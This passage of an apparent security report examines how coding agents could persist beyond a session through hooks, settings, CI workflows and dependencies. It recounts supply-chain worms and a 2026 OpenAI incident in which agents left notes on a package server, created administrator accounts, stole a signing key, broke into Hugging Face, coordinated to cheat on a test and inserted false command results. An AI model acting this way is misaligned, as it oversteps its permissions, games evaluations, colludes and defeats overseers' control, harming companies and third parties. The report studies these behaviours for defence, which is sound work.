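In all of this research and in both attacks, the goal came from an outsider, whose main difficulty was getting a harmful entry into a file that the developer's tools would trust. A misaligned agent has much less difficulty doing this because many of its legitimate tasks involve editing these files.

A misaligned agent would probably make different changes from the worm's. The worm's hooks started a program that sent stolen credentials to its operators, but an agent with no accomplice has nobody to send them to. Such an agent could more easily make a small change that affects later sessions, such as approving an action in advance or removing a rule.

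Suppose an agent has to stop for approval each time it runs a certain command. To finish its task, it adds the command to the approved list in the user's settings. The permission remains after the task ends, so overreach on a single task is enough to give every later session more freedom than the user chose to allow.

A change to the settings is more serious than a line in an instruction file because it can change the permissions themselves. Anthropic explains that instructions can influence what the model attempts but not what the harness allows, so a misleading line can only make a later session misuse the permissions it already has.

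The note's effect also depends on how the later model responds. The later session may run the same model with the same tendencies, which makes it more likely to follow the note. But it will have a different task, and it might ignore the note or mention it to the user. In a shared project, version control can show who wrote the note if the agent commits under its own name, but settings in a home folder usually have no such history.

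The trust prompt gives little protection against an agent that edits hooks, instruction files or settings. The user answers it when first opening a project, and the agent makes its edits later, in a folder the user has already trusted. A tool that rechecks the folder's contents at the start of each session would give more protection, because it would flag a hook changed by either an outsider or the agent.

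### Protected paths, managed settings and review

The most direct defence is to stop the agent from writing to these files without permission. Claude Code's protected paths include the folders that hold Git's data, the agent's own project settings, VS Code's tasks and Husky's hooks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the harness never approves writes to protected paths automatically, unless the user has made available the mode that bypasses permissions. OpenAI's Codex restricts Git's folder further. Its default sandbox makes the folder read-only even when the agent may write to the rest of the project.

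Claude Code also ignores project settings that would start sessions in bypass mode, or in automatic mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The user's own settings can select both of these more permissive modes, so in a container with a persistent home folder, they deserve closer protection than the project's settings.

Anthropic warns that the bypass mode skips permission prompts, including those for protected paths, and recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. This advice makes sense if the container is fully disposable. In the example environment, isolation would still protect the host machine, but an agent running without prompts could change the settings in its home folder, and the next container would load them.

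A company can close much of this gap with settings that only administrators control. Administrators can make Codex run only the hooks they supply and ignore those from users, projects and plugins. Claude Code has managed settings that no other settings file can override, and its deny rules apply even in bypass mode. These controls are much weaker if the agent can write to the managed files, so the company has to prevent that. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that companies seldom use Claude Code's managed settings securely and that the options are hard to understand. Managed settings should be easier to use in containers than on laptops, since the company can put the same locked file into every image.

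Managed hooks don't protect instruction files. People need to edit these files, so protecting them depends more on review. Tenable advises companies to require approval for any change to an agent's configuration, as they would for a change to the build instructions, and to check the files' hashes before an agent starts work. NVIDIA recommends security software that protects instruction files and monitors them for unexpected changes. Requiring a named person to approve changes to these files would partly address Mindgard's point about changes that reviewers overlook. But this works only for files in the shared repository, because people don't submit changes in their home folders for review.

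*Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) extends review to local files with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area so that the user can inspect them before they become permanent. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer user interactions than the usual setup, and the agents succeeded about as often. If these results hold up in daily use, a company could stage changes to the home folder without adding to the approval fatigue that worries OpenAI.

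More simply, the company could keep only the login token on the disk, instead of everything in the home folder. Engineers still wouldn't have to sign in again for every task, and the agent's settings, including its hooks and permissions, would load from the image each time. The agent would lose the notes it had made for itself, a real drawback on long projects, so some teams will prefer to keep the notes and have someone read them.

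## CI configuration and dependencies

Like hooks and settings, the CI configuration and the list of outside packages are stored in the shared repository, so they survive when a machine is wiped. They determine what code runs on every developer's machine and every CI runner, and on customers' machines if the team publishes its software.

### From a commit to a running program

A change begins as a commit, a saved set of edits with an author's name, a date and a message. The author then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the commits into the main branch, the version everyone works from. On many teams, a second person must read and approve the pull request.

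The CI system follows a workflow, a file in the repository that lists the commands to run and the events that start them. One of the first commands usually installs the project's dependencies, the outside packages it needs. The manifest file lists these packages, often with a range of acceptable versions. The package manager chooses a version of each one and of any packages they depend on. Many projects save these choices in a lockfile, which records exact versions and hashes so that later builds install the same packages. The build combines the code and its dependencies into a program, and a release makes the program available to users.

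| Step | What the system records | Who approves it | Why it comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Edits, stated author, date | Nobody | Full copies of the repository include its history |
| Review | Comments and the approving account | A reviewer, if the team requires one | After the merge, every new clone contains the change |
| CI workflow | A log of each run | The same reviewer, unless the team has stricter rules | The CI system reads the workflow again for every build |
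| Dependency resolution | A lockfile, if the project keeps one | Often nobody, for indirect dependencies | Every installation follows the manifest or lockfile |
| Build | A log, sometimes a signed statement of origin | Usually nobody | Every build repeats the same instructions |
| Release | Version number and publishing account | A maintainer or an automated job | Users and other projects download it |

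The author's name on a commit is unverified text unless the author has signed the commit cryptographically. In one of the attacks described below, some commits carried the name of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Microsoft therefore recommends checking signatures.

Fixing a workflow on the main branch may not be enough either. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes an attack on Kong Ingress Controller, a tool that routes network traffic. The maintainers had already fixed a flawed workflow, but the attacker used the old version, which was still on another branch. GitHub closed this gap in November 2025.

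If a repository doesn't require review, anyone with write access can add a workflow directly. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026, two GitHub accounts pushed a credential-stealing workflow to hundreds of repositories they had permission to change. The security company Socket found the workflow in tens of thousands of repositories, some of them inactive for a decade. A day later, it was still on the default branches that Socket examined, and it had run successfully. It also searched each repository's history, which can contain keys that developers have deleted from the current files.

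### The tj-actions compromise

Workflows often borrow steps from other projects. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI system, these steps are called actions, and anyone can publish one. The popular action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a change affects. In March 2025 an attacker altered it to write the secrets available to a build into the build's log, which anyone can read if the project is public.

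*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets. A headline in Vumetric's *CISA Warns of Active Exploitation in GitHub Action Supply Chain Compromise* (2025) puts the number of repositories at risk at over 23,000.

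The attack spread quickly because most workflows refer to an action by a tag, a label such as a version number. The action's owner, or an intruder with the owner's access, can move a tag to different code at any time. Every workflow that used a moved tag fetched the harmful code on its next run, with no new commit in its own project for the team to review. Using a fresh runner gave no protection, because it fetched the same code.

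StepSecurity, a company that monitors CI runners, detected the attack when a build contacted an unexpected network address. According to Security Affairs, StepSecurity estimated that the attack began at about 16:00 UTC on 14 March and reported by 23:00 that most versions of the action were compromised. Version 46.0.1 fixed the action, but projects still had to replace any secrets that had already leaked.

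The cause took much longer to establish. The retrospective survey first attributed it to a handover of control to the attacker, then corrected this in April 2026. The attacker had first exploited another project's flawed workflow, which ran outsiders' code with the project's own permissions, and then used stolen tokens to move from project to project.

Movable tags have caused more problems since then. Varun Sharma (2026) reported in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* that an attacker redirected every tag of another popular action in May 2026. Disabling two other compromised actions had stopped their harmful code from running but had not removed it, and in September they came back online with their malicious tags still in place. Zanki (2026) found in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* that this exposed thousands of repositories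 to the worm that had infected coding agents' settings earlier in the year.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 and infected hundreds of npm packages. It used install scripts, commands that npm runs automatically while installing a package. The worm's script collected credentials from the machine. It used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's packages, and stolen GitHub tokens to add malicious CI workflows to repositories. Uninstalling the infected package would not remove those workflows.

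The second worm, on 24 November 2025, was larger. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which together had over 20 million downloads a week. The worm published stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories. Datadog used these repositories to estimate that the worm had taken data from at least 500 GitHub users in at least 150 organisations.

This second worm also kept access through CI runners. GitHub lets a company connect its own machine as a runner by installing a small program that contacts GitHub, waits for jobs and runs them. The worm installed this program on infected machines and registered it with a repository the attacker controlled, so the attacker could run commands on a machine by starting a job. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) and Microsoft confirm the registration. Expel's *Stories from the SOC*, written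 by incident responders, calls it a persistent backdoor.

It is less clear whether anyone used the backdoor. Datadog Security Labs believed at the time that the attacker had not. Microsoft's list of detections mentions registered containers and "using them to gather credentials", but this could refer to the worm's automatic search rather than later commands from the attacker.

The attacker's runners probably gave less lasting access than the number of infections suggests. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* estimated that only 23 percent of infections were on developers' machines. Most of the rest were on CI systems, largely in containers. If a company deletes a container after each build, the runner inside it stops too. Runners would have lasted longer on developers' machines and on CI machines that serve many builds.

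Stolen credentials lasted longer, and Wiz found that over 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens still worked about a week after the attack. GitHub warns that an attacker can hold back some tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. The worm was also still spreading after six days, and on 1 December it created over 200 new repositories of stolen data in about 12 hours.

### Detection and clean-up at three companies

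A worm infected Postman, which makes tools for software developers, through an automated build. Chehab explains in *Root Cause Analysis* that the repository lacked a proper lockfile, so the build installed a newly infected version of a dependency. The build also had access to an npm token, and within about fifteen minutes the worm had used it to publish three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages.

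Staff reported the strange releases about three hours after the build, and Postman revoked the token 27 minutes later. It removed 13 of the packages itself, but npm's rules prevented it from removing the other four because public packages depended on them. Chehab says the infected versions were available for about six hours, but the accompanying timeline suggests that the last of them stayed up for nearly eleven, until npm's support staff intervened.

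The worm infected an engineer's laptop at the software company Trigger.dev. An intruder used the engineer's GitHub account for 17 hours without anyone noticing, and copied repositories 669 times. The intruder then overwrote 199 branches in 16 repositories within ten minutes. This triggered many notifications, and staff removed the account from the company's GitHub organisation about nine minutes after the first overwrite. They restored every branch within seven hours, but never found out which package had infected the laptop.

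Two ordinary settings limited the damage. Some of Trigger.dev's repositories had branch protection, which restricts changes to a branch, and it blocked four attempts to overwrite protected branches. The worm did not publish any Trigger.dev packages, because the laptop held no npm token and the company required a second login factor for publishing.

Microsoft advised victims to replace exposed credentials quickly, isolate affected CI machines and remove permissions that the CI system didn't need. Replacing every exposed credential is hard. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the May 2026 worm ran on the company's CI runners. Grafana Labs replaced every credential it believed the worm had taken, but missed one. Three days later an intruder used that credential to make a malicious commit and copy all of the company's repositories,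 then demanded a ransom.

Grafana Labs suspended all its GitHub applications, froze non-critical code changes for over a week and checked 1,200 repositories for tampering. It reverted the changes made by the accounts involved. Mandiant, an outside investigator, found no evidence of tampering in public code or in the production code delivered to users.

### What this means for a misaligned agent

A coding agent can edit manifests, lockfiles and workflows during ordinary work, just as it can edit hooks and settings. It does not need the stolen credentials or flaws that these attackers needed. In the example environment, the main obstacle to a malicious change is the reviewer.

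By changing CI configuration, an agent can also have a wider effect than it could from its own session, because CI runners may hold secrets that its container lacks, such as the credentials for publishing a release.

An agent that has to make a failing build pass might remove the security check that failed. If a reviewer approves the change, every later build will run without the check, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. An agent might also add an unfamiliar package because it solves a problem quickly. Every machine that installs the project's dependencies would then install that package's code, including code its maintainers publish later if the manifest allows newer versions.

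### What each defence proves

Required review blocks a change until an account other than the author's approves it, but the person using that account may miss a problem. PostHog, which makes product analytics software, was one of the first companies hit by the November worm. It had merged a flawed workflow on 11 September 2025, 74 days before the attacker used the flaw, according to Aikido.

PostHog then increased its review requirements for any change to a workflow file, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. Repositories can enforce such a rule by listing protected files and requiring one of a named group of people to approve any change to them. Workflows often call build scripts stored elsewhere in the project, so the list should include those scripts too.

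Pinning by hash replaces a movable label with the hash of the exact content. A lockfile does this for packages, and a workflow can do it for an action by naming a specific commit. Projects that had pinned tj-actions to an earlier commit would have kept getting the earlier code. But pinning a version doesn't make it safe. If someone pins a harmful version, every build will install it until someone changes the pin.

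Some companies therefore add a waiting period. Trigger.dev now refuses packages published in the past three days, and Postman planned to set a minimum age too. A three-day wait would have avoided Postman's infected packages, which npm or Postman had removed by the next morning. The wait also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions.

Short-lived runners serve one build each, so anything an agent leaves on the machine is lost when the build ends. But each new runner runs the same workflow and installs the same dependencies. It may also load a cache, a store of files that CI systems keep between builds to save time. The attackers who compromised the TanStack packages in May 2026 contaminated such a cache, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

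That attack also showed that signed build provenance doesn't guarantee a package is safe. Provenance is a statement, signed by the build system, of which repository, commit and workflow produced a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework for build security, sets requirements for it. A user who checks the provenance can detect a package that someone built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen token. But the attackers got their code into TanStack's genuine release process, so the malicious packages carried valid provenance. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case on npm.

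A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces an identical file. An outsider can then build the program independently and compare the result with the published file. Any difference means that something other than the stated source affected the build or the release. This comparison could have exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, because the attacker had put it in a release file that didn't match the repository. According to the retrospective survey, systems that automatically detect such mismatches are still a long way off.

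Provenance and reproducible builds connect a program to its source code. They can't detect a harmful change that a reviewer approved, because the change is then part of the source. Review and pinning therefore matter more against a misaligned agent that submits code through the normal process.

### YUL: a dependency check for coding agents

Most of these defences act after an agent has written its change. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, describe a check that acts earlier, through a hook in the agent's harness. When the agent tries to add a dependency to a manifest, YUL looks up the package in its public registry before the harness saves the file. It blocks the edit in three cases:

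- the agent has fixed the dependency to an older version than the latest release
- the agent has given a range of versions that excludes the latest release
- the package does not exist

YUL then sends the agent corrections and checks its next attempt. The third case matters because models sometimes output the names of packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

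The researchers used a coding agent to draft 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency, ten for each of six package systems, and checked the tasks by hand. They gave the tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and to OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs. The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent never added the expected dependency.

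Without YUL, Opus chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs (29 percent) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39 percent). Both did so in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs. For example, they specified version 4 of a common action when the latest release was 7.0.1. Agents did much better in systems such as npm, whose installation command looks up the latest version. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents relied on their training data.

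With YUL, Opus switched to the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it first chose an outdated version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. In two of the Opus failures, YUL didn't recognise an unusual way of declaring a dependency. In the third, Opus had chosen an older version for compatibility. Both DeepSeek failures happened because the model treated YUL's correction as unreliable.

YUL's corrections also replaced movable tags in GitHub Actions workflows with the hashes of specific commits. Agents that accepted these corrections pinned their actions, which would protect a project against a later attack like the one on tj-actions.

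However, YUL checks whether a version exists and is the latest, and a malicious version can pass both checks. The November worm published infected packages as updates with higher version numbers, so YUL would have directed an agent towards an infected package during the hours when it was the latest release. Waiting periods keep projects on outdated versions for longer, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but the worms show why a project might accept the delay. A better rule would probably require the latest release that has passed a short waiting period, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) shows that developers still disagree about how much to rely on delays.

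YUL is also designed to catch honest mistakes, so it wouldn't stop a misaligned agent from adding an existing package that does something harmful. Because it runs as a hook, a company should put it in managed settings that the agent can't edit.

### Review when agents write most of the code

Agents can produce code changes much faster than people can read them, and careful review takes a lot of work. During the clean-up at Grafana Labs, engineers completed 1,500 security-focused reviews of pull requests, and 2,300 more in a single critical repository to look for unauthorised changes. Most other code changes were on hold during this work, and no company could pause them every week.

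If agents also review code, the reviewing model may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote it. In the YUL tests, two models from different companies made the same kind of mistake in every GitHub Actions run. A reviewing model that relied on similar memorized information would have been unlikely to flag it.

A reviewing model might reject a correct change. In 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek treated YUL's advice as a possible prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model). In one run it wrongly stated that a genuine release didn't exist. Opus accepted the same kind of advice without suspicion, partly because Claude Code instructs the model to treat feedback from hooks as coming from the user. These tests concerned version numbers, so they don't measure how well models find malicious code. But they suggest that a company should use ordinary software to look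 up facts such as versions and hashes, rather than rely on a model's memory.

Misalignment makes shared blind spots more serious. If the same model writes and reviews a change, the tendency that led it to remove a security check may also lead it to approve the removal. Using a different model as the reviewer reduces this risk, although the YUL results show that different models can still fail together.

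The rule that someone other than the author must approve a change also needs rewording for agents. If a company gives one account to the agent that writes code and another to the agent that reviews it, the two can satisfy the rule without a person reading the change. If the agent has its own account and the developer who requested the work approves it, the repository records two accounts but only one person has looked at the change. A company can prevent the first case by not counting agents' approvals. To prevent the second, it can require approval from a person who didn't assign the task, at least for changes to workflows, dependencies and publishing settings. These are usually a small share of a project's changes, so people could still review them when agents review most of the rest.

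The package registries have added a similar check at the release step. PyPI (2025), the main registry for Python packages, recommends replacing long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones issued for each build, and suggests requiring a person's approval before publication. In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which makes a package installable only after a maintainer approves it with a second login factor (The Hacker News, *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026). An agent without access to the second factor can't complete the release alone. But the maintainer still has to know what is in the package, and reading the repository may not be enough, since GitHub warns that a published package can differ from its source.

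## Accounts and shared services: the OpenAI package-server incident of 2026

The package server in the example environment has its own user accounts, permissions and stored files, and it keeps running when a task's container ends. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI left notes, administrator accounts and code on a similar server in the company's research environment. No outsider directed them. The incident, which OpenAI described in a technical report in August, is probably the best-documented case so far of agents establishing persistence on their own.

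### Why accounts, tokens and shared services outlast a machine

If an agent creates an account on a server from inside a container, deleting the container does not delete the account, because the account is a record in the server's database.

A token, which lets a program use an account without a password, usually works from any machine. During the incident, agents obtained tokens valid for a year from a server that OpenAI had set up three days earlier, but they couldn't use the tokens to gain administrator access.

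A signing key gives more power than any one token. Many servers digitally sign the tokens they issue and later accept any token with a correct signature. Someone who copies the signing key can therefore make new tokens, including administrator tokens. Revoking the old tokens does little to stop this, so the defender has to replace the key.

Shared services also pass data between machines that are not otherwise connected. A package server keeps the packages it fetches in a cache. If one container can influence what the server stores, another can read it days later.

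OpenAI had given many of its research runs the same credential for the package server. When runs share a credential, the account name in a log doesn't show which run made a change. Revoking the credential also cuts off every run that uses it, so people are slower to do it.

### The environment and the agents

Each training or test run at OpenAI had its own isolated container. Depending on the work, the agent inside had tools such as a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Some runs had limited internet access through a controlled service, and others were supposed to have none. Containers fetched packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself.

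Most of the serious events happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI runs this test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, so it can measure a model's full ability. The agents also lacked the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI's products use.

Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available but ran here with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had trained the research model to be "highly persistent", meaning that it seldom gave up on a task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the July attack to the research model. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood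 Research, which study risks from AI.

### Notes, accounts and plugins

The first known file that agents wrote to the server dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, but its run had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the database if they found it.

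Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents could do this without hacking because the credential OpenAI had supplied for installing packages also allowed them to write files.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. An internal team noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about the same time, but OpenAI's report records no action in response.

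On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a different flaw to get administrator credentials for the server. Within 25 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. They also installed plugins, which are scripts that extend what the server can do, and by 29 June they were using the plugins to run commands on the server.

This was persistence in the full sense. The accounts kept access open, the plugins kept code in place, and the notes passed information and requests to agents that had not yet started. None of these depended on the container of the agent that created them.

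### The alert on 27 June and the outage on 4 July

On 27 June, one day after agents created the accounts, OpenAI had a chance to stop the run. A monitoring tool raised an alert because a program was checking many network ports in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

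If the responders had listed the server's administrators that day, they would probably have found the two new accounts. Instead, the agents kept their access for another week. Their heavy use of the server made it unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas, the plugins and related configuration changes.

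An ordinary check for new administrators and plugins on the package server could have found them much earlier. People rarely add either, so an alarm should produce few false positives.

OpenAI took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July it brought a rebuilt server online. It stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could request. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that the new server started empty, without the notes. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which later confirmed a fix, according to Fortune (2026).

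### A new message board on 8 July

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight, agents reached the public internet through the new server, and at 16:01 UTC on 8 July one of them left the first message on a new board. They had found another way to leave notes, using only the permissions needed to install packages.

The main board started about seven hours later. Wijk and colleagues followed the agent that created it. Its task was impossible to complete as intended. The agent noticed that it could add entries to the server's cache and that many other agents were using the same server, so it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing on the board. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

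Most of the discussion was about ways to cheat on the test. Some agents searched for credentials to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find information there about the tasks and scoring. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

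The agents also left footholds at Hugging Face. They installed a program there that kept collecting new commands, and used a stolen key to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

### How work continued from one run to the next

The board provided the continuity that a model lacks. The first agent to write on it had little of its budget left when another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, so the first agent passed on its notes. The second agent later assigned work to hundreds of others.

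The board also preserved information when OpenAI's system reset a container. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state, without the record of its recent actions, but its messages stayed on the server. One agent mentioned in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some messages under its own name. Agents began to store copies of their notes on the board so they could recover them after a reset.

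Some agents left scripts in their containers that would send information about the scoring program to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped. The scripts could not help the agents that wrote them. They are a small but clear example of code that an agent meant to run after its own session ended.

These events weaken Anthropic's argument that someone would probably notice if a large piece of information spread to hundreds of agents' sessions. At OpenAI, far more information than that spread through a package server's cache for eleven days before the company's investigation uncovered it, perhaps because few people have a reason to read one.

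### The signing key and the second discovery

On 13 July, agents ran code on the new server and copied its signing key, which let them make administrator tokens that the server accepted. OpenAI did not notice the theft at the time.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found key material and token-making code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read. These agents, which ran on another unreleased model, used the material to make a new administrator token. OpenAI explains that agents able to make new credentials whenever they needed them did not need to keep a program running on the server.

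This is the clearest case of persistence in the incident, because one group of agents regained access with a copied key that another group had left behind. Checking a server for unfamiliar accounts and programs is not enough, because a copied key can look like an ordinary file in a cache. Another copy of this key had also already gone to an outside website.

From the package server, agents gained control of the system that manages the containers. They also used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store, including credentials for the tool that monitored the agents. An alert about unusual identity-related activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July started the investigation, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later.

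In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and shut down six groups of containers that agents had created. OpenAI also reimaged the machines it knew agents had compromised and started a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. It blocked research containers from using the package server, then removed the server from that environment.

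OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack only during this work. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them, but Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to its own break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this a favourite detail of the talk in which OpenAI first described the sequence of events.

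| What agents left | Where it was | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from May to early July | First server | OpenAI replaced the server with an empty one on 6 July |
| Administrator accounts and plugins from late June | First server | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
| Notes from 8 July onwards | Second server | Responders disabled the storage areas on 20 July |
| Signing key and token-making code | Second server's cache; a copy of the key on an outside website | Other agents used the cached material on 19 July; OpenAI then removed the server |
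| Altered container image under a trusted name | Second server's cache | OpenAI found no evidence that any run used it |

The altered image could have been the most troublesome of these. Agents placed it in the cache from 9 July onwards so that a test machine would load it instead of the genuine one. If a machine had restarted and fetched it, the restart itself would have run the agents' code.

### What the first clean-up missed

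The work of 5 and 6 July was a fairly thorough response to a compromised server. It removed the accounts, plugins and notes, and closed the route agents had used to become administrators. No source reports that any of those footholds survived on the second server.

But the conditions that had produced them were still there. Thousands of agents again shared one server that they could write to, and many again had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up only 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

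OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the message board at the time or did not see why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen such activity in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June.

Wijk and colleagues record that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but neither they nor OpenAI give the reasons. The fixes dealt with a software flaw, a shared credential and certain kinds of request, which suggests that OpenAI saw the problem as a vulnerable server that it had now repaired. That may explain why work resumed so quickly. If OpenAI had seen the problem as a group of agents actively looking for ways to communicate, it would have had reason to expect another attempt.

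Outside commentary has focused on these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in monitoring and governance. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

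### Whether training caused the recurrence

Some of the agents in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed. According to a timeline posted by skybrian, that training began on 11 June, and the model had access to the package server and to earlier agents' messages. Training, unlike use, changes a model's parameters, so if the model learned to look for a message board during training, erasing the server could not have removed what it had learned.

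OpenAI presents some evidence for this. It reviewed the models' written reasoning from past training runs and found that agents had, in rare cases, used improvised channels to work together, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding systems more often. OpenAI concludes that training "likely" made the idea of using the package server as a message board more obvious to the agents.

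This does not show that training caused the board to return. A proper test would compare the research model with a similar one trained without the first board, and nobody has reported such a comparison. Wijk and colleagues could not run one because investigating how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit and OpenAI had blocked access to the model, even for its own researchers.

A simpler explanation is that a shared server and a blocked task are enough to lead agents to start a message board. They were evidently enough in May, when the agents had no earlier board to learn from. The agent that started the main July board also reasoned in a way that fits this explanation. It tested what the server allowed and worked its way step by step to the idea of messages, although a model that had learned the habit in training might reason the same way.

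On present evidence, training probably made a new board more likely, but one may well have appeared without it. Under this report's definitions, the board's return was repetition, not persistence, because nothing on the first server remained in effect. The reuse of the signing key on 19 July was persistence regardless of what the models had learned, because it depended on a file.

### How far the independent assessment goes

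Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the main board. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 of free model use. It also set the period, agreed on the seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where noted.

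The independent investigation supports OpenAI's account of the July message board and the attack on Hugging Face, but it provides much less evidence about persistence on OpenAI's own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the compromise after 13 July, the quality of the company's response and its planned remedies as out of scope. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the 6 July clean-up. The public depends mainly on what OpenAI has chosen to report about the June accounts, the decision to continue on 27 June and the reuse of the signing key.

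Readers objected to these terms in the comments on the copy posted to the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One asked why nobody outside the company was investigating how agents had gained control of OpenAI's cluster. Another argued that an assessment should not be called independent if its subject can edit it and can refuse access next time. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice and given them more data when the first set proved too small.

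The commenters also disliked the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, as an analyst. The investigators relied heavily on it because they had far too much text to read themselves. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that its analysis often favored the agents it was reviewing, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception, although they found no case of it.

Another difficulty is that at least 96 of the transcripts contain false command results that agents had inserted. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different logs, but they are hard to reconcile. A company investigating its own agents would benefit from comparing their transcripts with network and server logs stored on a system that the agents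 can't reach.

### What the incident says about ordinary coding agents

Several conditions made this case extreme. The tasks were about hacking, the usual safeguards were off, and the main model was experimental and had been trained to keep going. Some agents were also allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers get, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to test how much the safeguards matter. Using the system prompt and harness from its products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99%. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The results favour OpenAI's own products, but a reduction that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

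The May notes are more relevant to everyday work. The agents that left them were filling in spreadsheets and looking for data files, and OpenAI had not asked any of them to attack anything. They could leave notes with the permissions they already had. An ordinary coding agent that can't find a file could plausibly do the same, especially if the harness gives it no other way to ask for help.

To create administrator accounts, the agents had to find and exploit unknown flaws, which they have less reason to attempt during an ordinary task. But the failed attack on the server on 8 May happened during the spreadsheet task, so a company can't assume that only agents with hacking tasks will attack a shared service.

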